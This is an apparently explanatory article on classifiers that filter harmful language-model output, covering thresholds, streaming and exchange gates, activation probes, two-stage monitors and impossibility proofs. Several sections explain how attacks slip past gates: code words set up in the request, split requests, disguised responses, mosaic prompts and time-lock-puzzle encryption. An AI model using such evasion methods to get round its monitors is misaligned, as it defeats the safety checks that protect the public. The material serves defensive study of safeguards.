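# Output gates on language models: how classifiers that filter harmful responses are versioned, and whether attacks on the model also get past them

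## What an output gate is and why models need one

An output gate is a classifier that reads what a language model writes and blocks harmful responses before they reach the user. Companies that offer chatbots and AI agents run output gates because safety training, the usual way to stop a model from giving dangerous help, works most of the time but not always. Output gates are also called output classifiers, guard models, output filters and safeguards. The model whose responses the gate checks is called the primary model.

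A primary model gets its abilities from a very large body of text, some of it toxic or dangerous. In safety training, the developer then teaches the model to decline requests for things like weapon-making instructions while still helping with ordinary ones. A reply that declines is called a refusal. Developers also use red teaming, in which people or other models deliberately attack the system to find failures, and then train the model further on the results. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around these protections and extracts harmful information from the model. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single attack strategies that work on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons.

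A harmful response that the primary model produces despite its safety training is a residual failure. An attacker doesn't need to be skilled to cause one. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sent 647 harmful requests from three public test sets to Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, eight times each. The model answered 60 of them at least once. When Karne reworded the requests to imply their aim instead of stating it, the model answered 340. It answered 12 in the bluntest wording. Softer wording turned a refusal into an answer for 344 requests, and for 297 of those, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful.

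Better safety training makes models refuse more jailbreak attempts. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve that Astra did not refuse.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier sorts things into classes, in this case harmful and harmless. Most classifiers compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the gate blocks. If s(y) is the score of a response y and τ is the threshold, the gate blocks y when s(y) > τ. It can go wrong in two ways:

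- A miss is a harmful response that scores at or below τ and gets through. The miss rate is the share of harmful responses for which this happens, P(s(y) ≤ τ | y is harmful).
- A false positive is a harmless exchange that scores above τ. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the gate blocks, P(s(y) > τ | y is harmless).

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tuned a prototype to stop as many attacks as possible, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a real product. For a later system, they tried many pairs of thresholds, one for the request classifier and one for the response classifier, and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. That system, which also had better training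 data, raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

Harmful content is rare in ordinary use, so a false positive rate that sounds low in a research paper can be too high for a product. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) reports self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts sampled at OpenAI. Suppose a gate with a 1% false positive rate checks 10,000 exchanges, of which four (0.04%) are harmful. Even if it blocks all four, it also blocks about 100 harmless ones, so about 96% of its blocks are mistakes.

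Which error is worse depends on the use. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (Artificial Analysis) recommends a permissive setting for creative tools and consumer chat, where a few misses are tolerable, and a strict one for clinical tools, where a single miss may not be. Anthropic leans towards strictness in cybersecurity, where it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

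A miss rate also means little without knowing which harmful responses it was measured on, because a block adds nothing if the model would have refused anyway. Karne compared seven monitors at the same 1% false positive rate and found that each caught requests the model refuses 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as requests the model answers. Those monitors judged only requests, not responses, so the factors do not carry over to output gates. The same reasoning still applies, so the miss rate that matters for a gate is the one measured on residual failures.

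### Two requests, from the user and back

A service might run both an output gate and an input filter, a classifier that scores the user's request before the primary model answers. One user wants to store household cleaners safely and asks which ones give off poisonous gas when mixed. Another wants instructions for producing a chemical weapon and uses a jailbreak to hide that aim.

Both requests reach the input filter first. The cleaning question should pass, though a filter that reacts to the words "poisonous gas" may block it by mistake. If the filter recognises the weapons request, it blocks the request before the primary model runs, which saves compute. But the filter examines only the request, so a weapons request that is disguised well enough gets a low score and passes through.

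The primary model then writes its response. The first user gets a list of products to keep apart, unless the model is overcautious and refuses. The model may also refuse the weapons request. In that case, safety training alone has prevented a harmful response, and the output gate lets the refusal through. If the jailbreak succeeds, the model writes the instructions, and the output gate is needed to block them.

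The output gate scores the model's response. It has an advantage over the input filter because a response that gives usable instructions contains the harmful material itself, however innocent the request looked. If the score exceeds the threshold, the second user gets no instructions. Otherwise, the harmful response gets through. The gate also scores the list of cleaning products, and a crude gate may block it for naming toxic gases. Some gates use information besides the response text. An exchange gate also reads the request, and a probe reads the primary model's internal activations instead of its text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses both.

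Even when the gate correctly flags a response, a mistake in delivery can let harmful text reach the user. A service can hold back the whole response until the gate has scored it, which keeps the user waiting. Or it can stream the text as the model writes it and stop when the score crosses the threshold, but by then the user may already have the beginning. During the red teaming of Anthropic's prototype, one report looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a deployment bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had correctly flagged the response.

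Nobody can take the text back once the user has it. A provider can still analyze its records for patterns of misuse and act against accounts, and both OpenAI and Anthropic include this kind of analysis among their safeguards. The weapons request and the cleaning question both had to get past the same three layers before any text reached the user, so every added layer needs a low false positive rate of its own.

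### What happens after a block

The simplest outcome is a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that on its developer platform, the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text, while a classifier's refusal carries a machine-readable stop reason. Anyone measuring a gate needs this distinction to avoid counting the model's refusals as the gate's. A classifier's refusal can come before any output or partway through a response, and in the second case Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text.

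A gentler option is fallback, which sends the blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's Claude Fable models do this for most blocked requests, with a visible notice. The idea is that a weaker model can do less damage with a harmful request, while users with harmless requests still get an answer, if perhaps a worse one. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback. Users can also switch fallback off. A block then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model manually.

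In a review step, a person or another classifier checks the first alarm before the final decision. Cunningham and colleagues run a classifier that needs little compute on every exchange and send only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The first classifier can then raise many false alarms without disturbing users. For Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that watches for unauthorised actions by the model. When it pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may have to review the action before it continues. Asking the user makes sense there because the monitor is checking the model's actions, but it would not make sense for the weapons request, which comes from the user.

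A service can also discard the blocked response and have the model try again. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) used this method to protect study participants, running each response through OpenAI's moderation classifier and resampling any that were flagged until one passed. Resampling works well when harmful responses are occasional accidents, but it is a bad idea against a successful jailbreak, because the model may keep producing harmful responses and each new sample gives the gate another chance to miss one.

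### History: from content moderation to guard models

Output gates developed from the tools that websites use to moderate what people post. In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Markov and colleagues described the classifier behind OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, a service that developers can call to check a text. They wanted to check what models write because providers want assurance that their models keep to the rules, and because some customers, such as those in education, need tighter control than others. Their classifier scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and separately for three especially severe subcategories. Harmful text was so scarce in real traffic that the team used earlier versions of the classifier to choose which samples people should label for training, which found up to 22 times more harmful material.

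A year later, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tried a much simpler method in *LLM Self Defense*. They showed a finished response to a second language model, which could be another copy of the one that wrote it, and asked whether the text was harmful. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, this caught 98% of GPT-3.5's own harmful responses and all of Llama 2's, with no false alarms. Llama 2 caught just as many but wrongly flagged 9% of its own harmless responses and 38% of GPT-3.5's. When the question came before the text instead of after it, the 9% rose to 42%. The test was small, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each model, and the researchers had hand-picked openly harmful examples from Llama 2. The models could often recognise their own harmful responses when shown them again, but the results do not establish how well the method would work against someone who was also trying to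 fool the judge.

In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that existing moderation services suited chatbots poorly because they enforced fixed policies, ran on small models and did not let outsiders retrain them. They said the services also treated the user's words and the AI's words alike, although users mostly ask for help and the AI provides it. Llama Guard therefore had separate instructions for judging requests and responses. Meta trained it on three quarters of a set of about 14,000 prompts and responses labelled by the company's own red team, and tested it on the rest. The model begins its verdict with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it gives that word serves as the score. Meta published the weights, so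 anyone could run or adapt the guard.

Guard models in use in 2026 include Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Some take a written policy at run time, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. Artificial Analysis, in partnership with NVIDIA, compared these models only on requests, so the comparison doesn't show how they rank as output gates.

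### Why add a gate instead of retraining the model

Developers train models to refuse jailbreaks they discover, and Sharma and colleagues tried this before they turned to classifiers. In their early experiments, training on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code, and the trained models remained open to several known universal jailbreaks. With a separate classifier, the team could respond to a new weakness by generating new training data for the classifier, without changing how Anthropic trained the primary model.

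Output gates are useful partly because developers can update them quickly. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and by the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Retraining the primary model would have put its other abilities at risk, since changing its weights can alter behaviour unrelated to the problem. A faulty gate can let harmful responses through or block too much, but it doesn't change the model's underlying abilities, such as mathematics.

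The gate has drawbacks. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved system used 23.7% more computation. Someone who attacks the model can attack the gate too, and anyone who has the primary model's weights can run it without a gate. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat gates as one layer on top of refusal training, and OpenAI put much of its new effort for Astra into the model's own refusals. That seems right, because when the model refuses a harmful request, there is no harmful response for the gate to miss.

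How much the extra layer is worth turns on two questions. Can a developer change the gate on its own schedule, while the primary model stays as it is? And does an attack on the model also defeat the gate? The arithmetic shows why the answer about attacks matters so much. The chance that a harmful request succeeds is

The probability that an attack gets a harmful response past the filter, the model and the output gate is P(filter passes the attack) × P(model complies, given that the filter passed the attack) × P(gate misses the response, given that the filter passed the attack and the model complied).

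If each factor is one in ten, one harmful request in a thousand succeeds. But the last factor applies only to responses produced by a successful attack, which may look quite different from the harmful text the developer used to test the gate. If the attack that gets the model to comply also makes its response look harmless, that factor can approach one. The gate then adds almost no protection, and about one harmful request in a hundred succeeds. Karne found shared failures of this sort among monitors that read requests, with no attacker involved. Of 21 pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

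## How an output gate reads a response

An output gate classifies a response using only the input it receives. It has to infer what question the text answers if it doesn't receive the request, and predict how the text will end if it must decide while the primary model is still writing. Designers choose what the gate reads and when it decides, and attackers try to exploit the information it lacks as a result.

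The simplest gate scores the complete response once, as in the self-check that Phute and colleagues tried. A streaming gate updates its score as tokens arrive. The table compares these two with the exchange gate and the probe. One product can combine several designs.

| Design | What it reads | When it can block | What it has no access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished-response gate | The complete response | Before the user receives anything, if the service holds the text back | The request, and any meaning that depends on it |
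| Streaming gate | The response so far | At any token | The rest of the response |
| Exchange gate | The request and the response | While the model writes or afterwards | The user's other conversations |
| Probe | The primary model's activations (the numbers it computes internally at each token) | At any token | The user's other conversations, and any harm that leaves no pattern the probe has learned |

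### Training a gate from written rules

Anthropic's system of January 2025 had an input filter and a separate output gate, both of them language models that the company fine-tuned for the job. Training such a classifier takes a great many labelled examples, and real examples of people extracting weapons instructions are scarce. Sharma and colleagues therefore generated most of the data from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that describes what the classifier should block and what it should allow. They did it in four steps:

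1. The team writes the constitution. The harmful side of its chemical-weapons rules covers acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The harmless side covers topics such as common medications, high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, so the question about storing cleaning products falls on the permitted side.
2. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to assist but not to refuse, writes requests for every category and then harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
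3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. The meaning stays the same, and so does the label.
4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones, including long attacks and attacks spread over several turns.

The team also added large pools of harmless text from contractors. The harmless half of the constitution matters because, without it, a classifier can score well on its training data by reacting to chemistry as a topic, and then it blocks students. At a fixed false positive rate, classifiers tended to catch more attacks when they were larger or were trained on more data or more kinds of transformation.

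The team can easily change the rules by editing the constitution and generating a new data set. But the synthetic examples contain only the kinds of harm and disguise that somebody thought to describe, or that a model invented from those descriptions. Cunningham and colleagues, who built Anthropic's next system, list training data that more closely resembles real traffic as a future improvement.

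### Scoring a response before it is finished

The 2025 output gate produced a score after every token. Its training data, however, had only one label per response, harmful or harmless. Write h = 1 for a harmful response and h = 0 for a harmless one, and let pₘ be the probability of harm that the classifier reports after m of the n tokens. Training minimised

L = λ · L_text + Σₘ BCE(h, pₘ), with m running from 1 to n.

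BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. It equals −log p when h = 1 and −log(1 − p) when h = 0. L_text measures how well the classifier predicts ordinary text. Including it in the loss keeps fine-tuning from damaging what the model had already learned, and λ sets its weight.

This penalty causes a problem at the start of a response. Suppose two responses open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, but one then turns to weapons. The classifier is trained on that opening once with the label 1 and once with the label 0. The total penalty, −log p − log(1 − p), is lowest when p is one half, so the classifier learns to give the harmless opening a 50% probability of harm because harmful text sometimes follows it. A streaming gate stops a response at the first score above its threshold. If that threshold is below 50%, the gate cuts off both users'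 responses during the opening.

Sharma and colleagues dealt with this partly by training on the highest score so far instead of the current one. That matches how the gate operates, because once it stops a response, later harmless text can't undo the decision. It also rewards a classifier that keeps its score low until it has good evidence. But only the highest-scoring token then teaches the classifier anything, which can make training unstable. The team blended the two. If sₘ is the current score,

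pₘ = (1 − ω) · sₘ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₘ),

where ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

### Why a response can look harmless without its request

"Use the second one, and double the amount if it's cold" could be advice about paint or about something dangerous, depending on the question. Many answers in ordinary conversation depend on the question in this way. An attacker can exploit this by using the request to define code words for the response. A gate that reads only the response then gets the code words without their definitions, so it has little evidence for judging whether the response is harmful.

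Sharma and colleagues foresaw this and trained the input filter to block requests that tried to set up a code. The system therefore depended on the input filter to catch the part of the attack that the output gate couldn't read. In later testing, Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that got past both classifiers, neither of which received both the request and the response. The attackers broke up the harmful request so that the input filter missed it, and had the model disguise its answer so that the output gate missed it.

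Anthropic's answer was an exchange gate, which scores the request alone first, then keeps scoring as the response arrives, a batch of tokens at a time, with the request still in its input. A request split into pieces often becomes recognisable in the response, because the model has to put the pieces back together to answer it. If the primary model learns a code from the conversation, the exchange gate has the same information, though it still has to interpret it.

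The exchange gate needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when the team also gave it the response. Compute for the classifiers rose by 50%, since a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than a smaller one, now read every response. Red teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often per query, and the refusal rate on production traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.038%.

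Disguising a response also hurts the attacker, because it makes the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, under two attacks of this general kind. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. That loss would matter to an attacker who wants correct instructions for a long procedure. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

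### What a probe computes

The exchange gate was accurate but expensive, because a second language model had to process everything the first one read and wrote. A probe avoids this by reusing work that the primary model has already done. At token t, it takes the activations ψₜ, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds the results:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b.

The result is a logit, a raw score that can be any number. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50%. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer of the model, and it did worse with fewer layers. Activations at each token depend on everything before it, so the probe has indirect access to the request as well as the response.

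The probe takes very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, it needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

On its own, this formula makes a jumpy detector. A single odd token can produce a high logit in an otherwise harmless answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the logits over a window of the last M tokens:

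z̄ₜ = (1/M) · (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁), where the last subscript is t − M + 1.

The team set M, the number of tokens in the averaging window, to 16. Suppose fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of +8. Scored alone, the last of these has a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average logit is −3.25, or about 4%, so the gate doesn't block the response. Harmful instructions usually span many tokens, so their average stays high. The probe performed worse with windows much longer than 16 tokens. In deployment, the team replaced the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the software then needs to store only one number between tokens.

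Smoothing doesn't solve the problem of the harmless opening. For that, the team changed how much each token counts in training:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(h, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/κ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/κ).

Both sums start at t = M, the first token with a full window behind it. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's harm score is highest. A very small constant κ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token, while a very large one spreads it almost equally across all tokens. Anthropic used κ = 1.

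For example, a harmful exchange with only two scored positions might have an averaged logit of −4 in the opening and +4 once the instructions begin, which gives weights of about 0.0003 and 0.9997. Because the whole exchange is labelled "harmful", the low score on the opening would incur a penalty of about 4.02 without weighting. Weighting reduces that penalty to about 0.001, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

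If a harmless exchange gets the same two scores, the weights don't change, but the +4 is now the mistake, and the probe's loss is almost the full 4.02. Training therefore penalizes a single confident false alarm heavily, which matches its effect in use, where one flag cuts off the rest of the response. The team also tried the running-maximum approach from 2025 on the probe, and it did worse.

In tests on about 7,000 stored jailbreak exchanges, the probe performed nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, which is a good reason not to let it block anything on its own.

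### Two stages, and what they cost

The January 2026 system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs the probe on every exchange while the model writes. If the probe's score stays below a threshold, nothing else happens. If it goes above, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, which reads both the request and the response. The final score combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

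A probe logit of 1 and a classifier logit of −3 give a combined logit of −0.8, or a 31% probability of harm. If the classifier logit were +3 instead, the combined logit would be 1.9, or 87%. Combining the two helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The exact weights matter little, since an even split did almost as well in the team's tests.

The probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so only about one escalated exchange in 110 ended in a block. The other 94.5% of traffic never reached the classifier. A harmful response among them got through without a second check, however good the classifier is. The miss rate of the whole system is

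P(probe does not escalate) + P(probe escalates, but the final score is too low),

with both probabilities taken over harmful responses. To keep the first term small, the team had to accept many false alarms from the probe.

Most of the savings come from the probe using almost no compute. In an intermediate version, a small language model screened all traffic using about a third of the compute of the larger classifier, which then checked about 10% of the traffic. If one run of the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, that version used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. With a probe in place of the small model and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total is about 0.055 units, roughly one eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues measured the same ratio.

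| System | Classifier compute (2025 design = 100) | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange gate | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The compute figures compare the gates with one another, not with the primary model. If the 23.7% overhead of the original 2025 system held for the design in the top row, the newest gate would add less than 1% to the primary model's compute. This is a rough estimate, because the two teams used different classifiers and guarded different models.

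The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured when they rebuilt the 2025 design themselves. Anthropic presents the 0.05% as an improvement on the 0.38% from 2025, but that figure came from a classifier with a different constitution and a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. The single exchange gate refused less than the final system does, but the final system clearly uses less compute.

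### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI uses a similar structure, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, places the response in a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. The safety reasoner resembles OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

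Both companies run a low-compute check first. Anthropic's probe checks for harm, while OpenAI's classifier checks for a topic. A topic is easier to recognise than an attack, and the classifier can recognise one without data on the latest jailbreaks. But it also sends a biology student's homework to the safety reasoner, along with everything else about biology, which uses compute but doesn't block the student. A topic check could still fail if the attacker disguised the subject. OpenAI now bases some of its topic classifiers on activations as well as text, and escalates a conversation if any of them flags it.

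For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers that monitor for signs that the model is about to write something harmful. When one fires, the system pauses the stream and a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the response; otherwise the stream resumes. This delays only suspicious responses, so OpenAI doesn't have to choose between making everybody wait and releasing text too early. Unlike a text classifier, an activation classifier is tied to a particular model. According to the card, activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each one.

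OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, confirms that this model too has biological classifiers separate from its own refusals. SecureBio tested versions of the model with those classifiers on and off. An early version rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening when the classifiers were off, but every version with full production safeguards refused all of those requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused the requests even without the classifiers.

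### What the impossibility proofs assume

Some researchers have used theorems to argue that no gate of this kind can work. The theorems are sound, but each depends on assumptions that a real gate may not meet.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider gates that judge text by its meaning rather than by matching it against a list of banned words. They begin with computer programs. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Malware is defined by its behaviour, and only some programs are malware, so no gate can sort every program a model might write into safe and unsafe without error.

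Rice's theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines and responses of limited length. The theorem also rules out only a perfect gate. It allows gates that block some harmless programs and miss some harmful ones, as all the gates in this section do.

The paper's main theorem covers responses of limited length. It has three premises:

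- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its output if the user explains how. Encryption is an example.
- If a text is forbidden, then a transformed version is forbidden too, provided that the user can reverse the transformation.
- The gate reads only the output and doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.

These premises imply that the gate must forbid every output or none. Suppose it permits some text A and forbids some text B. A reversible transformation can swap A and B and leave all other text unchanged. The model might have produced A by applying this transformation to B, and a user who knows the swap can turn A back into B. By the second premise, the gate must forbid A, which contradicts the assumption that it permits A.

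The argument is valid, but defining a transformation that turns B into A requires already having B, and an attacker who has the dangerous text doesn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would have to use a general-purpose transformation, chosen without knowing the output. Many of those produce text that looks nothing like a normal answer, and a gate can block text it can't interpret, although this also blocks some legitimate users of encryption or unusual formats.

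The first premise was doubtful in 2023, when models often made mistakes with such instructions, and the paper relied on code-running tools to compensate. It is more plausible for today's models, but Claude Opus 4 lost accuracy under disguise, so the premise didn't fully hold for that model either. The third premise matters most for gate design. The paper states that the theorem doesn't cover exchange gates, which read the input and output together, and that it didn't consider methods based on a model's internals, which include probes. Falling outside the theorem doesn't guarantee that either will succeed, since the request might describe the transformation as a complicated program, and then the difficulty with programs returns.

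Another argument in the same paper also applies to exchange gates. Many harmful things consist of harmless parts. A user who knows how the parts fit together can ask for each in a separate conversation, and a gate that judges one conversation at a time will have nothing to block. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. Their extreme case is a gate that permits only two different responses. If the model follows instructions well enough, a user can have those responses stand for 0 and 1 and extract any text one bit at a time.

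The extreme version isn't very practical. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters takes 16,000 conversations, and every response has to encode part of the same page. Ordinary mosaics are a more serious problem, but the user must know the overall structure and which parts to request. The smaller the parts, the more the user must already have worked out. If the parts were single letters, for example, each would be harmless, but a user who could arrange them into a weapons manual would not need the model's help.

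The practical remedy is to look beyond a single conversation, as providers already do when they search their records for misuse. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products, and the company lets businesses that build on its models attach an identifier for each end user. Such measures are slower than a gate and may act only after the user has several of the pieces, but they rightly assess the person rather than each response.

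Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, take a different route, through cryptography. Their central theorem concerns input filters that are much faster than the model they protect. That is a realistic condition, because a filter as large as the primary model would double the bill. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. In the classic version, the solver must compute

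r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the only known way is to square r again and again, t times in a row, and extra computers don't help. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to a time-lock puzzle and hides the result in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the faster filter doesn't. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

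For this to work, the model has to look for hidden puzzles in its prompts, solve them and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues construct such a model for the proof. They accept that its behaviour may look contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. That is a reasonable reply, but the theorem establishes only that some models can't be protected by a fast input filter, not that any model in use is one of them.

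The theorem also has little bearing on a gate that acts later, because the primary model has already solved the puzzle by the time it answers. An output gate reads the answer, and a probe reads activations from after the decoding, so neither has to repeat the work that the input filter could not do. The paper concludes that filters outside the model's internals cannot make it safe, which if anything supports using probes.

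Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output gates that looks stronger, because it holds even for gates with more computing power than the model. For any model, the theorem constructs a second, malicious model whose harmful outputs no efficient gate can distinguish from the original model's outputs. But the proof defines harm through a "harmfulness oracle", which represents whether an output is harmful in the real world and which neither the model nor the gate can consult. The harm lies in a puzzle hidden in the text that is too hard for any efficient gate to solve.

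That description might fit a business plan whose damage nobody could foresee from reading it, but it fits weapons instructions poorly. Instructions help a novice only if the novice can read them, and a novice can't solve a puzzle that defeats every efficient algorithm. If harm is easy to recognise in the text, an output filter is trivial to build, as the paper points out. If the user has a key that makes the text readable, the gate's problem is that it lacks the key, and an exchange gate might find it in the request.

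## How much residual failure a gate removes

The impossibility proofs don't give a miss rate for any real gate. Finding one takes measurement, and a short formula shows what to measure. Let F be the event that the primary model writes a harmful response, and M the event that the gate lets that response through. A user receives harmful text only if both happen:

P(harm released) = P(F) × P(M | F).

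This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any model and gate, including pairs that tend to fail together. P(F) is the rate of residual failure, which safety training reduces, and P(M | F) is the rate at which the gate misses those failures. These are the last two factors of the earlier three-part product, so in a service with an input filter they cover only the requests that got past that filter.

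Suppose attackers send 10,000 requests and the model gives a harmful response to 400 of them. A gate that misses 5% of the harmful responses releases 20, while one that misses 40% releases 160.

Both percentages can describe the same gate. Imagine one that blocks every openly harmful response but misses half of the disguised ones. On a benchmark where one harmful response in ten is disguised, its miss rate is 5%. If 320 of the 400 real failures are disguised, it misses 160 of them, or 40%. In general, if a set of harmful responses contains several kinds, with kind k making up a share qₖ of the set and the gate missing a fraction mₖ of that kind, then

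miss rate = Σₖ qₖ · mₖ.

A good benchmark can estimate each mₖ but not the shares, which depend on which requests the primary model fails to refuse. Models refuse blunt requests most reliably, so these are rarer among residual failures than in a typical test set. In Karne's experiment, for example, Gemma answered far more requests when the wording only implied the aim.

The shares also change whenever safety training improves. If a new version of the model stops producing the 80 openly harmful responses, 320 failures remain and the gate still misses 160. Its miss rate rises from 40% to 50%, although the gate hasn't changed and users receive no more harmful text.

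### One gate, several miss rates

In published tests, the performance of guard models varies widely with the kind of attack. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models on requests, reasoning and final responses. When the attack encoded the request to hide its meaning, two of the strongest guards, YuFeng-XGuard-8B and PolyGuard-8B, had F1 scores of only 35% and 30% on final responses. F1 combines the share of harmful responses that a guard finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a score that low means the guard missed many harmful responses, raised many false alarms, or both.

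Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put an 8-billion-parameter guard around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model with weak safety training. The guard checked both requests and responses. Two automated attackers that could adapt to the guard tried to get harmful answers. One recombined stock sentences around the request, and the guard cut its success rate from 74% to 3%. The other used a language model to rewrite the request itself. It succeeded 22% of the time without the guard and 19% with it, on about a thirtieth of the search budget. Each figure comes from a separate search, so 19 divided by 22 isn't strictly the guard's miss rate. Still, a test using only the first attacker would have made the guard look far more effective than it was against the second.

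A safeguard can also block many attacks yet add almost no protection. The same researchers attached a probe that read only prompts to Llama-2, which refuses far more than Vicuna. The probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, or 64%. The results were still almost the same as with no defence, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed on the model anyway.

### The automated evaluation of January 2025

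The best-known test of a complete system comes from Sharma and colleagues. They guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the input and output classifiers from their later system, both based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They attacked this system with ten questions about chemical weapons, combined with published jailbreak techniques, techniques that Anthropic's own testers had found, and text transformations such as translation. They discarded any attempt that failed to get a harmful answer even from a model without safety training. The main test used 5,681 held-out attempts built from techniques absent from the classifiers' augmented training data.

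One language model turned disguised text back into plain English, and another then graded the answers. An attack counted as a success only if the response wasn't a refusal and answered the original question. The response also had to cover at least a quarter of the topics found in answers from the model without safety training, including at least two distinct harmful topics.

The two classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86%, with safety training alone, to less than 5%. Together they therefore let through at most about 6% of the attacks that succeeded against safety training alone (5 ÷ 86). They also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable increase on questions about chemistry. Language models that the team instructed to act as classifiers, without fine-tuning, caught fewer attacks and refused more ordinary traffic.

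The 6% belongs to the pair, so it isn't the output gate's miss rate. A smaller test in the same paper separates the layers, using a sample of prompts from the human red teaming of the earlier prototype:

| System | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Safety-trained model | about 14% |
| Safety-trained model and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety-trained model and both classifiers | 0.5% |

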